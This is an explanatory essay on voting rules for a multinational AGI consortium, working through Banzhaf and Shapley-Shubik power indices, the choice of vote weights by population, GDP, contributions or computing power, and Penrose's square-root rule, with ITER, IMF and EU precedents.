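# Voting formulas for a multinational AGI consortium: square-root weights and double majorities

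## Votes, thresholds and power: what a designer needs to know first

In a multinational AI consortium, several governments jointly own and oversee a project to develop advanced AI. The members contribute money, computers or staff, and together they decide matters such as which company does the work, what the finished system may do and when to release it. They will not always agree, so the founding treaty needs a voting formula that sets how many votes each state has and how many are needed to pass a decision.

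Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, worked out the first part of the theory behind such voting formulas in 1946, with the UN General Assembly in mind. Economists and mathematicians have since applied the theory mainly to the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states vote on EU law. An AI consortium would differ from both bodies because one member would probably contribute far more than any other. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. The leading state, meaning the member with the largest share of whatever the project depends on, is the United States in most proposals. A formula has to give the leading state enough say to persuade it to join, while leaving the other members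 enough to make their membership worthwhile.

### Who has proposed a consortium

Writers on international AGI governance have often taken the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, added Intelsat, the international body that built and owned the first global communications satellite system. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they used the system. Forethought favoured the general pattern of weighted votes with larger majorities for important decisions, but left the membership and voting shares of an AI version to future work.

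The *Blueprint*, a November 2025 memo by 29 authors that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts, proposes a different membership. Its "bridge powers" are countries with substantial AI talent, data and computers but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone, so neither the United States nor China would belong. Abecassis and colleagues want rapid decisions, an appointed leadership with room to act, and none of the long consensus procedures that slowed some earlier joint projects. They give no voting formula. They would use CERN's system of proportional contributions to scale a member's access and licensing rights, but a state's access could easily differ greatly from its voting power.

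The philosopher William MacAskill went into much more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The note lists nine founding members, includes a draft treaty and ties votes to money invested, with 52% for the United States. MacAskill offers it as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It is still the most useful proposal for a designer because it is specific enough to calculate with.

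On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland were launching the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The initiative pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory will start with more than €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), and the laboratory will not seek a profit. The head of the Polish research institute IDEAS sits on its advisory committee, according to a caption in Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). That committee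 only advises, so the seven governments sharing the laboratory will still need a rule for making decisions when they disagree.

The plan seems to have grown out of an earlier one by France, Germany and the Commission for a "European Frontier AI Initiative". In *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, Bertuzzi reported in February 2026 that its funding, location and leadership were all undecided. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, advised its founders in *Frontier AI initiative* to mix technical and political people on the board and lower committees, and to move away from consensus. This is close to what Abecassis and colleagues recommend, but neither text discusses in detail what follows from the advice. Without consensus, some government will sooner or later lose a vote on something it cares about, and the voting formula determines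 which governments lose and how often.

Not every international AI body is a consortium in this sense. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China describes as a vehicle for cooperation and global governance (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Bodies that coordinate or supervise also have to vote, but their members do not own a common project, so the question of what each has contributed hardly arises.

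### Weights, quotas and vetoes

A member's voting weight is the number or share of votes it holds. Designers usually calculate weights from a measure of size, such as population, money paid in or computing power. The quota is the share of votes, members or population that a decision needs to pass. It should be above one half, because otherwise two opposing groups could each meet it and pass conflicting decisions. A simple majority is anything over half. A qualified majority is any threshold above one half that the treaty sets, such as two thirds. Some bodies, including the EU Council, use a double majority, which requires a decision to pass two counts, such as one of states and one of population.

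The quota also determines how many votes it takes to block a decision. If there are T votes in all and the quota is Q, a group holding more than T − Q votes can block, because the remaining members cannot reach Q. Such a group is called a blocking minority. With ten votes in all, it takes four votes to block under a quota of seven and five under a quota of six. Raising the quota therefore makes decisions harder to pass, because smaller groups can block them.

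A member that holds more than T − Q votes has a sole veto, meaning it can block a decision without any partner. A treaty can grant a sole veto explicitly, but one can also result from the vote weights and the threshold. Under unanimity, every member has one. A sole veto is weaker than control, which is the ability to pass a decision alone and requires Q votes. A leading state may well be able to block any decision without having enough votes to pass one alone.

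### Luxembourg's one vote

A state with 6% of the votes can have much more or much less than 6% of the influence. The six states that founded the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted a voting rule in 1958 that shows this. In their Council of Ministers, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes.

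Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members voting yes had exactly 11 votes between them. That was impossible because every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never change a Council decision until the first enlargement brought new weights in 1973. Steven Brams and Paul Affuso were probably the first scholars to demonstrate this, in 1976, according to the literature review in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025).

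Luxembourg's weight would have given it some power if the quota had been one vote higher or lower. With a quota of 11, Luxembourg would have been decisive whenever the others voting yes had exactly 10 votes, which happens in 6 of the 32 ways the other five can divide. Belgium, with twice the votes, would also have been decisive in 6 of 32. With a quota of 13, Luxembourg would have been decisive in 4.

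A voter's share of the power can also exceed its share of the votes. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2018), in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, give the example of a shareholder with 51% of a company's stock. Under a simple majority that shareholder wins every vote, so 51% of the votes carries 100% of the power and the other shareholders, like Luxembourg, have none. The American 52% in MacAskill's note would likewise carry all the power on questions decided by a simple majority.

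### How to measure voting power

Voting power means how often a member's vote changes the result. The usual measure goes back to Penrose and to John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who arrived at it independently in 1965. It needs no data beyond the weights and the quota, and for a small body a patient person can do it with pencil and paper:

1. Write down every combination of members that could vote yes. With n members there are 2ⁿ of these, including the one with nobody in it.
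2. Add up the votes in each and mark the combinations that reach the quota as winning.
3. In each winning combination, take the members out one at a time. If the votes that remain fall short of the quota, that member is decisive in that combination.
4. Count each member's decisive cases, and divide by the total number for all members together.

The figure that comes out of the last step is the Banzhaf index, a member's share of all the decisive cases.

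In an example with a quota of 6 votes, members A, B, C and D have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. Of the 16 possible combinations of members, seven win and nine lose. The losing ones are the empty combination, each member alone, and the pairs AD (5 votes), BC (5), BD (4) and CD (3).

| Voting yes | Votes | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 9 | A |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B |
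| A, C, D | 7 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | none |

In the row for A, B and C, for example, the other two still have 6 votes if B leaves and 7 if C leaves, but only 5 if A leaves, which is too few, so only A is decisive. In the last column, A is decisive 5 times, B and C 3 times each and D once, for a total of 12. The Banzhaf indices are therefore 5/12 for A (42%), 3/12 each for B and C (25%) and 1/12 for D (8%). B has three votes and C has two, but their power is equal by this measure.

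Słomczyński and Życzkowski set out a shortcut for larger bodies. The number of cases in which a member is decisive is twice the number of winning combinations that contain it, minus the total number of winning combinations. For A this is 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. The shortcut works because every winning combination without A still wins when A joins it, so these pair off exactly with the winning combinations in which A is present but superfluous. A spreadsheet can easily handle the 512 combinations of nine members, but the roughly 134 million combinations of twenty-seven are better handled by a program.

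The same count also gives the probability that A's vote decides the outcome if every combination is equally likely. Each member belongs to half of all combinations, 8 of the 16 here, and A is decisive in 5 of those 8. This fraction is called the absolute Banzhaf index. Penrose showed that a member's chance of ending up on the winning side is one half plus half of this index. That chance is 81% for A and 56% for D. For Luxembourg in 1958 it was 50%, the same chance a non-member would have of matching the result by tossing a coin.

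The assumption that every combination of votes is equally likely is a strong one, because governments have allies and some of them nearly always vote together. Suppose D always follows A. Together they have five votes, and B and C cannot reach six on their own, so A in practice has a sole veto that the treaty does not give it. The index for the four separate members does not reflect this. Słomczyński and Życzkowski acknowledge that their measure concerns the power that comes from the rules, and that actual power shifts from vote to vote depending on how opinion divides.

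This limitation matters less than it may seem when drafting a treaty, because the voting rule may outlast the alliances of the year it was signed, and a rule that is fair only if certain members keep agreeing is hard to defend. There is also some technical support from Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, who compared the standard indices for the EU with a model in which the members and the Commission act strategically. According to a summary by Kovács and colleagues, the results were quite close, provided that all participants' preferences came independently from the same distribution. It is doubtful that this condition would hold in a consortium with one very large member and several of its military allies, so it would be sensible to compute the index twice, once for the members separately and once with the likely blocs merged.

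### The Shapley–Shubik index

The main rival measure is the Shapley–Shubik index. It treats members as joining the yes side one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is the pivot. A member's index is the share of all possible joining orders in which it is the pivot.

Both indices use the same decisive cases, but the Banzhaf index counts each case once, while the Shapley-Shubik index counts it once for every order that produces it. If a member is decisive in a combination of s members out of n, the number of such orders is (s − 1)! × (n − s)!, where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to that number (and 0! is 1). With four members, this gives 2 orders for a combination of two or three and 6 for all four together, out of 24 orders in total. In the example with a quota of 6, all the decisive cases fall in combinations of two or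 three, so they get the same weight and the two indices agree exactly.

If the quota rises to 7, the pair AC and the trio BCD no longer win, which leaves five winning combinations: AB, ABC, ABD, ACD and ABCD. A is decisive in all five and B is still decisive in three, but C and D are now decisive only in ACD. The Banzhaf indices become 50% for A, 30% for B and 10% each for C and D. The Shapley–Shubik indices are 58%, 25%, 8% and 8%. A's share is higher on this index because its decisive case in ABCD counts for 6 orders, while every other decisive case counts for 2.

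The choice between the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices depends on what the vote is about. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, whose distinction Kovács and colleagues adopt, separate power as influence over an outcome, which they connect with Banzhaf, from power as an expected share of a fixed prize, which they connect with Shapley and Shubik. Influence is the better description when a consortium votes on whether to release a model, because there is no prize to divide. A vote on how to allocate computing time or profits is closer to dividing a prize. The arguments about square roots and quotas in the EU concern influence, so the Banzhaf index suits them, with the Shapley-Shubik index as a check. The two usually give similar results, but Kovács and colleagues found an unusual case in their study of EU enlargement in which the indices ranked the members differently.

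### Passing, preventing, initiating

Because the Banzhaf index always adds up to 100%, a body that passes nearly everything and one that passes almost nothing can have identical indices. In the four-member example, D was decisive once under either quota. Its share still rose from 8% to 10% when the quota went up, because C was decisive less often.

The American sociologist James Coleman addressed this in 1971 with three measures, all calculated from the counts already made. The power of the body to act is the number of winning combinations divided by the number of all combinations. A member's power to prevent is its number of decisive cases divided by the number of winning combinations, which gives the share of passing decisions that would fail if the member changed its yes to a no. Its power to initiate is the same number of decisive cases divided by the number of losing combinations, which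 gives the share of failing proposals that would pass if the member changed its no to a yes.

The four members' yes and no votes can fall in 16 combinations. They can act in 7 of these (44%) with a quota of 6, but in only 5 (31%) with a quota of 7.

| Member (votes) | Quota | Banzhaf | Shapley–Shubik | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (4) | 6 | 42% | 42% | 71% | 56% |
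| B (3) | 6 | 25% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| C (2) | 6 | 25% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| D (1) | 6 | 8% | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| A (4) | 7 | 50% | 58% | 100% | 45% |
| B (3) | 7 | 30% | 25% | 60% | 27% |
| C (2) | 7 | 10% | 8% | 20% | 9% |
| D (1) | 7 | 10% | 8% | 20% | 9% |

Changing the quota by a single vote has given A a power to prevent of 100%, which is a sole veto, but has also reduced its power to initiate from 56% to 45%. Whether A is better off depends on whether it mostly wants to get things done or mostly wants to be sure that nothing happens without it. The number of A's decisive cases doesn't settle this, because it is 5 under both quotas. A leading state that fears losing control of its own technology will care about the power to prevent. Its partners, who would like the project to do things that the leading state might not choose by itself, should look at their own power to initiate, which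 shrinks for every one of them in this example.

The power to act falls steeply as the quota rises. Suppose nine states have one vote each. If a decision needs five votes, 256 of the 512 possible combinations of yes and no votes pass it, exactly half. If it needs six, 130 do, or about 25%. Under unanimity only one does, so each member's power to prevent a decision is 100% and its power to initiate one is 1 in 511. Abecassis and colleagues and the Centre for Future Generations both ask for fast decisions, which in these terms means a high power to act. A designer can calculate how much of that power a given safeguard removes.

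### Nine founding members

This comparison of voting formulas uses the nine founders in MacAskill's Forethought note as its membership list. They are the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence with one another, and four countries that are essential to producing advanced chips. Taiwan would also qualify as essential to chip production, but the note leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. MacAskill concedes that the list is unrepresentative of the world's population and defends it on grounds of feasibility. The note allots votes by investment, but most of the formulas that scholars have developed start from population, so the example uses rounded population figures.

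| Member | Population (millions) | Share of total | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 | 44.7% | Five Eyes |
| Japan | 124 | 16.3% | chip supply |
| Germany | 84 | 11.1% | chip supply |
| United Kingdom | 69 | 9.1% | Five Eyes |
| South Korea | 52 | 6.8% | chip supply |
| Canada | 41 | 5.4% | Five Eyes |
| Australia | 27 | 3.6% | Five Eyes |
| Netherlands | 18 | 2.4% | chip supply |
| New Zealand | 5 | 0.7% | Five Eyes |
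| Total | 760 | 100% | |

The United States has nearly three times the population of Japan and 68 times that of New Zealand, so the nine-member consortium is a harder test for the European formulas than the group they were designed for. In the population figures that Słomczyński and Życzkowski used for an EU of 27 states, Germany was the largest member with 17% of the total. If votes were proportional to population, Germany would have a sole veto only under a quota above 83%. The consortium's eight smaller members have 420 million people, about 55% of its total, so any quota above that would give the United States a sole veto.

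## Choosing what to count: people, money, computing power or use

Population is only one possible measure of size. The American share of the nine-member consortium could range from 11% to more than 90%, depending on what the treaty counts. The last column of the table shows what the United States could do alone if decisions needed two thirds of the votes.

| Size measure | US share | Largest partner | US alone, under a two-thirds quota |
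|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 11% | all equal | can neither block nor pass |
| Population | 45% | Japan, 16% | can block |
| GDP, 2026 | 59% | Germany, 10% | can block |
| Money paid in (MacAskill's note) | 52% of all votes, 78% of the founders' | not specified | can block, and can pass if only founders vote |
| AI computing power, October 2025 | about 93% of the G7 total | not known | can block and pass |

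The GDP row uses 2026 projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which put the American economy at $32.6 trillion and the nine together at $55.3 trillion. The table has no rows for use of the product, which does not exist yet, or for negotiated weights, which can be whatever the negotiators agree on. If votes are weighted by computing power, the United States can pass decisions alone under any quota below 93%.

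### States and people

Giving each state an equal vote, which takes only statehood into account, is the normal arrangement. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, reports that only about 20% of international organisations after the Second World War used weighted votes. The rest gave states equal votes and decided by majority or unanimity.

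When each member has an equal share of the vote, that share changes only when members join or leave. Under this rule, states can increase their combined influence by joining separately. Germany and the Netherlands each have a vote among the nine founders, whereas at ITER, the international fusion project in southern France, the EU's members share one seat through Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community.

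Population weights give each state votes in proportion to the number of people it represents. Population changes slowly and is hard to fake, so members would mostly argue about definitions, such as whether to count residents or citizens. But a populous new member could take most of the votes. India has about 1.45 billion people, nearly twice as many as the nine founders together. If it joined, it would have about 66% of the votes under population weights, compared with 7% under GDP weights.

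### GDP and the IMF's formula

GDP is a rough guide to what a state can afford to pay, and statisticians already publish it for nearly every country. It is less stable than population because comparing countries' GDP depends on exchange rates. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) explains that its projections hold real exchange rates for the advanced economies at their average over four weeks in February and March, which implies 154.7 yen to the dollar for 2026. If the yen were worth 10% more, Japan's GDP in dollars would rise by over $400 billion, more than New Zealand's GDP, even if Japan produced nothing extra.

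Revised statistics can have an even larger effect. When Nigeria moved the base year of its national accounts from 2010 to 2019 and counted more of its digital and informal economy, its GDP for 2019 rose by 40.8%. The new figures are presumably better, and nothing suggests that Nigeria revised them to gain influence. But a member whose votes depended on GDP would have a good reason to finish such a revision just before the weights were next recalculated.

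The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, has the best-known formula of this kind. Each member has a share that determines how much it must pay in and most of its votes, and that guides how much it can borrow. Confusingly, the IMF calls this share a quota, although it is a measure of size and not a threshold for passing decisions. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* (2012) sets out the formula that members agreed in 2008:

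share = (0.5 × Y + 0.3 × O + 0.15 × V + 0.05 × R)^0.95

Each letter stands for the member's percentage of a world total:

- Y is GDP, with a 60% weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40% on GDP adjusted for differences in prices between countries.
- O is openness, meaning all current payments to and receipts from abroad, averaged over five years.
- V is variability, meaning how much those receipts and flows of capital fluctuate, as a sign that the country might need a loan.
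- R is official reserves of foreign currency and gold.

The IMF calls the exponent of 0.95 a compression factor. Raising numbers to a power below 1 shrinks the ratios between them, and the IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The American economy is 119 times the size of New Zealand's, for example, and the exponent reduces that ratio to 94. Applied to the GDP shares of the nine founders, it lowers the American share from 59% to 56% and raises New Zealand's from 0.5% to 0.6%. The square-root rule uses an exponent of 0.5, which has a much larger effect.

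The IMF needed some compression because its variables partly measure the same thing. Across all members, GDP at market rates has a correlation of 0.92 with openness and 0.95 with variability, so the formula counts a large economy's size three times. Its correlation with reserves is only 0.41. Although reserves carry a weight of just 5%, dropping them would shift 1.7 percentage points of the total toward the advanced economies, and the United States would gain the most.

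Members therefore have reason to dispute every variable. One dispute is whether openness should include the full value of trade or only the value a country adds to the goods passing through it. Counting the full value would favor a trading hub such as the Netherlands. A country could also raise its share by accumulating reserves, but the formula averages these over twelve months, so a purchase just before the count would not help much.

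The formula only guides the outcome. In the last review before 2012, the IMF used it to distribute 60% of the increase in members' shares and relied mainly on other considerations for the rest. In its Diriyah Guiding Principles of April 2026, the IMF (2026) acknowledged that members disagree on whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, which include simplicity and broad acceptability. It also said that members have agreed to work on a new one. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI consortium that hopes to settle its weights with an index, because the IMF's members have been unable to agree on four quantities that governments have measured for decades.

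### Money paid in

Weighting votes by financial contributions rewards willingness to pay as well as ability. A rich member can raise its share by paying more, as fast as the treaty allows. Treaties usually prevent this by fixing the shares in advance, but the shares may then no longer match what members pay. Forethought quotes a criticism that ownership shares at the World Bank were close to financial contributions at the start, but that some large shareholders, above all the United States, now have more influence than their current costs would justify.

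Besides the American 52%, MacAskill's note for Forethought gives the other eight founders 15% of the equity between them. It reserves 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that agree to stop training frontier models, with half divided equally and half by population. Later investors, including companies, can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Each founder's share determines its payment, since founders pay in proportion to their equity. MacAskill chose the American share because he thought the United States would accept nothing less than a majority.

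The voting power that comes with the United States' 52% also depends on who else can vote. Under the note, companies can hold equity but only countries can vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 68% of the votes, just over two thirds, because only the remaining 77% of the equity would carry votes. If only the nine founders voted, it would have 78%. To avoid this, the treaty would need to set the United States' share of votes separately from its share of equity. If the eight partners divided their 15% by GDP, New Zealand would have about 0.2% of the equity. The note gives seats on the board of governors only to countries with more than 1% of the investment, so New Zealand would not have a seat despite being a founder.

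ITER is the closest existing case, since its seven members are jointly building one expensive machine. Its founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires that votes "reflect" contributions but leaves the numbers to the council's rules of procedure. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) describes the draft rules. During construction, Euratom pays 5/11 of the cost (45.5%), and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay 1/11 each (9.1%). Euratom has three votes, the others have one each, and a decision needs six of the nine votes.

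In the draft, the EU (represented by Euratom) has 33% of ITER's votes and bears 45% of the cost. Forethought mistakenly gives 45% as its share of the votes. If votes had matched costs exactly, Euratom would have had five of 11 and the other six members six between them, so any quota of seven or more would have given Euratom a sole veto. Euratom instead has three votes of nine and the quota is six, so the other members have exactly enough votes to pass a decision against it. The European Commission said the system was meant to respect contributions "without giving a predominant position to a single Member".

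Under this rule, Euratom is decisive in 41 combinations and each other member in 11, which gives Euratom a Banzhaf index of 38% and the others 10% each. The largest payer's share of power is therefore larger than its share of the votes but smaller than its share of the payments.

In the later operating phase, Euratom's share of the cost falls to 34%, and the draft gives it six of the 20 votes. Japan and the United States have three each, and the other four members have two each. A decision needs 11 votes from at least four members.

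The weighted votes apply to only some of ITER's decisions. The treaty requires unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget, admit a member or change the voting system. On most other matters the members must first try to reach consensus. Euratom, as host, must also agree to any decision on safety or environmental protection.

ITER also shows how to count contributions that are not money. Members provide more than 80% of the construction resources in kind, as components and seconded staff. They divided the components into about 90 packages and agreed in advance on the value of the work. An AI consortium would need a similar price list if members could pay in chips, electricity or engineers, because a member that set the value of its own contribution could inflate its votes. The Netherlands would have a particular interest in this, because neither its population nor its GDP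 reflects how much the project would depend on it for chip production.

### Computing power

Computing power is the measure closest to what an AI project runs on, but it is the worst for balance. A chart in the memo by Abecassis and colleagues puts the American total in October 2025 at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. The rest of the G7 had 79,000, which gives the United States 93% of the G7 total. Its share among the nine founders would be somewhat different, because the G7 includes France and Italy but not Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand or South Korea. Even if the other eight founders had three times the chart's figure for the rest of the G7, the United States would have 82%.

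Such counts go out of date quickly. According to the memo's projections, five planned EU "gigafactories" will each supply more than 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Together, that would be over six times the 79,000 in the chart, if the chips were comparable. The cost of the leading computing cluster is also projected to nearly double every year, from $3 billion in 2025 to more than $20 billion in 2028. Regular recounts would keep the weights current, but they would also reward members for building more computers. That seems at odds with one of MacAskill's reasons for wanting the project, which is to let its members slow down.

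A member could also inflate its total by exploiting how computing power is defined. A data centre in the Netherlands that belongs to an American company could count for either country, and a government could rent capacity for the month of the count. Counting only the computers that members commit to the project would be more sensible. MacAskill's note would put 50% of the project's data centres in the United States, so if votes followed their location, the American share would be 50% instead of 93%.

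### Use and negotiated weights

Weights based on use give more votes to the members that rely most on the product. This suited Intelsat, whose members paid for the satellite capacity they used. An AI consortium could count paid queries to its models, but only after it had trained one. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training it does not. Votes based on use would therefore reflect running costs but not the investment in training that has to come first.

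Use could change within weeks, and it is the easiest of these measures to inflate, since software can send millions of pointless queries. Charging the full price for each query would discourage this, but then counting use would be another way of counting money paid in. Use might be a better basis for dividing up computing time than for deciding whether to release a model.

Negotiated weights do not depend on any statistic. Examples include the four, two and one votes of the EEC's founders and the weights in the EU's later Treaty of Nice. Such weights favour members that bargain well or can credibly threaten to walk away, and they stay the same until the members reopen the treaty. No member can raise its weight by changing how it counts something. But negotiated weights provide no rule for a newcomer's weight, so every enlargement requires another negotiation. Most weights probably involve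 some bargaining anyway. ITER's members, for example, negotiated the cost shares that their votes are supposed to reflect.

### Rules that count two things

Several bodies combine measures instead of choosing one. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in developing countries, uses a double majority. Under its founding Instrument, a proposal put to a formal vote in its council needs support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have provided 60% of the contributions. This means neither donors nor recipients can pass a proposal without some support from the other group. A single donor that had provided more than 40% of the contributions could still block a proposal alone.

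The International Energy Agency, which the main oil-importing countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis, combines equal and weighted votes. Its 1974 founding agreement gives each member three general votes and divides another 100 according to oil consumption. An ordinary majority needs 60% of the combined votes and half of the general ones. The United States started with nearly half of the oil votes but only about a third of the combined total, so the equal votes prevented it from having the sole veto that oil votes alone would have given it. If the nine-member consortium gave each founder three votes and divided another 100 in proportion to GDP, the United States would have 62 of 127, or 49%. It would still have far more votes than any partner, but could no longer win a simple majority alone.

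The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys and runs Europe's shared supercomputers and AI computing centres, weights votes differently depending on the decision. Under its 2021 founding regulation, the EU has half of the votes on the governing board. The participating states share the other half equally on general matters, but in proportion to their contributions when the decision concerns a particular supercomputer. Because the EU has half of the votes, any quota above 50% gives it a veto. An AI consortium could also vary its weights by subject, for example by using contributions when it buys computers and population when it decides what a model may do.

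### Should votes follow citizens or payers?

The case for counting population is that a consortium's decisions would affect people, and there is no obvious reason why an American's interests should count for more than a Korean's. This argument is stronger for AGI than for a fusion reactor, because people who never paid for the system would have to live with it. The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people, so counting their citizens equally still leaves out everyone else. That is a good reason to widen the membership, but hardly a reason to give the citizens inside it unequal votes. A technical objection is that votes in proportion to population do not give citizens equal influence, a problem the square-root rule is meant to correct.

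The case for weighting votes by contribution is that the states with the most to offer will not join otherwise. MacAskill defends the American majority this way, arguing that the likely alternative is a project the United States controls completely. Forethought mentions the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining and seems to have lost the United States as a member after developing countries refused weighted voting. It also notes that Britain and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which weights votes by contribution, though they received only about 3% and 1% of the votes. But it warns that states may accept such small shares only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in large sums.

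But payers have accepted less than a proportional share of the votes before. Euratom agreed to pay 45% of ITER's construction costs for 33% of the votes. It also got the reactor in Europe, but the United States would get more than votes too under MacAskill's plan, including half of the data centres and a secure supply of chips. Forethought suggests that the partners could also threaten to stop supplying chips or chipmaking machines, and that they would bargain better if they formed a coalition before approaching Washington. So the claim that payers will stay away seems right if the leading state gets no more than an equal vote, but much weaker if its share of the votes is somewhat smaller than its share of the costs.

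Some proposals combine people and money. In June 2024 the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign for a global AI treaty, suggested in *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* that a treaty-writing assembly should initially weight votes by population and GDP. Its reasons were that states differ greatly in power and that three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. It did not say how to combine the two measures. A simple average would give the United States 52% of the vote among the nine founders, which happens to be MacAskill's figure. In an assembly open to every country, the same average would give the United States about 15% and China about 17%.

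## Turning population into votes: Penrose's square-root rule

If votes were proportional to population, the United States would have 68 times as many as New Zealand. Penrose argued that proportional votes give citizens of large states too much influence. Under his square-root rule, a state's voting power is proportional to the square root of its population, which reduces the ratio between the two countries from 68 to about 8.2.

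Penrose hoped that the UN would become a kind of federal world government, as Machover (2007) recounts in *Penrose's square-root rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. The cold war ended that hope, and researchers forgot the rule. Banzhaf rediscovered it while studying American county governments and the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the US president. Machover and Felsenthal proposed it for the EU Council in 1997, in what was probably the first such proposal in an academic journal.

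### The chance of breaking a tie

Penrose's argument concerns citizens who can influence an international body only through their own government. The citizens of each country favour or oppose a proposal, whether or not they formally vote on it, and their delegate casts the country's votes with the majority. Penrose assumed that each citizen is equally likely to favour or oppose the proposal and that citizens decide independently, like separate tosses of a coin.

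One person's vote changes the national result only if all the other votes split evenly. With three voters, the other two can vote in four ways, and two of these are ties, so the third voter is decisive half of the time. With five voters, 6 of the 16 ways the other four can vote are ties, or 37.5%. In general, if there are N = 2j + 1 voters, the other 2j can vote in 4ʲ ways. The number of ties is the number of ways to choose which j of them vote yes, so

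chance of being decisive = (2j)! / (j! × j! × 4ʲ)

Factorials of millions are impractical, but for large n Stirling's approximation replaces n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ, where e is about 2.718. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, carry out the substitution. The top of the fraction becomes √(4πj) × 4ʲ × (j/e)²ʲ and the bottom becomes 2πj × (j/e)²ʲ × 4ʲ. Most of this cancels, leaving √(4πj) / (2πj), which equals 1/√(πj). Since j is about half of N,

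chance of being decisive ≈ √(2/(πN))

The approximation is good even for small groups. With 101 voters it gives 7.94%, and the exact figure is 7.96%. If everyone voted, the chance would be about 1 in 2,800 in New Zealand and 1 in 23,100 in the United States. The United States has 68 times as many people, but an American's chance is smaller only by a factor of 8.2, the square root of 68.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński explain the square root by comparing the vote to a random walk. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly and steps right for heads and left for tails. After N tosses the walker is typically around √N steps from the start, so the chance of being exactly at the start shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In a national vote, each yes is a step right, each no a step left, and a tie is a return to the start.

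### From the citizen to the council

A citizen's influence on the consortium is the product of two chances:

citizen's influence = chance of being decisive at home × chance that the country's vote is decisive in the council

A country's absolute Banzhaf index is the chance that its vote is decisive in the council. A citizen's chance of being decisive in a vote at home is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the country's population. The citizen's influence on the council is the product of these two chances, so for citizens everywhere to have equal influence, each country's index must be proportional to √N.

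If power in the council were proportional to population, an American would have 8.2 times as much influence as a New Zealander (68 divided by 8.2). If every state had equal power, the ratio would be reversed. Among the nine founders, square-root weights would reduce the American share of the votes from 44.7% to 25.5% and raise New Zealand's from 0.7% to 3.1%. Penrose's rule applies to voting power rather than to these weights, and the two match only if the quota is right. The Jagiellonian Compromise is designed to set that quota.

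### Malta, Italy and Spain

Another argument for the rule is that population weights count people who disagree with their delegate's vote. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine that most Maltese favour a proposal, that Italians favour it by 30 million to 29 million, and that all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. Italy's delegate cannot split the country's vote, so under population weights Italy's yes counts for 59 million people. With Malta's 400,000 or so, the yes side has 59.4 million and defeats Spain. But only about 30 million people want the proposal, and at least 72 million oppose it.

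Square-root weights would not have changed this result, because Italy and Malta would still have had a majority, with 56% of the three countries' votes instead of 58%. Italians split 30 million to 29 million in this vote, so their delegate should count for only 1 million people. If all Italians agreed, the delegate should count for 59 million, so no fixed weight can be right in both cases. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, make the general point that whatever the weights, the council will sometimes differ from a vote of all the citizens.

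In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch looks for the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the council's vote and a referendum of everyone. If citizens of different countries decide independently of one another, the best weight for a state is proportional to its expected margin, which is the number of its citizens who agree with their delegate minus the number who disagree, averaged over many proposals.

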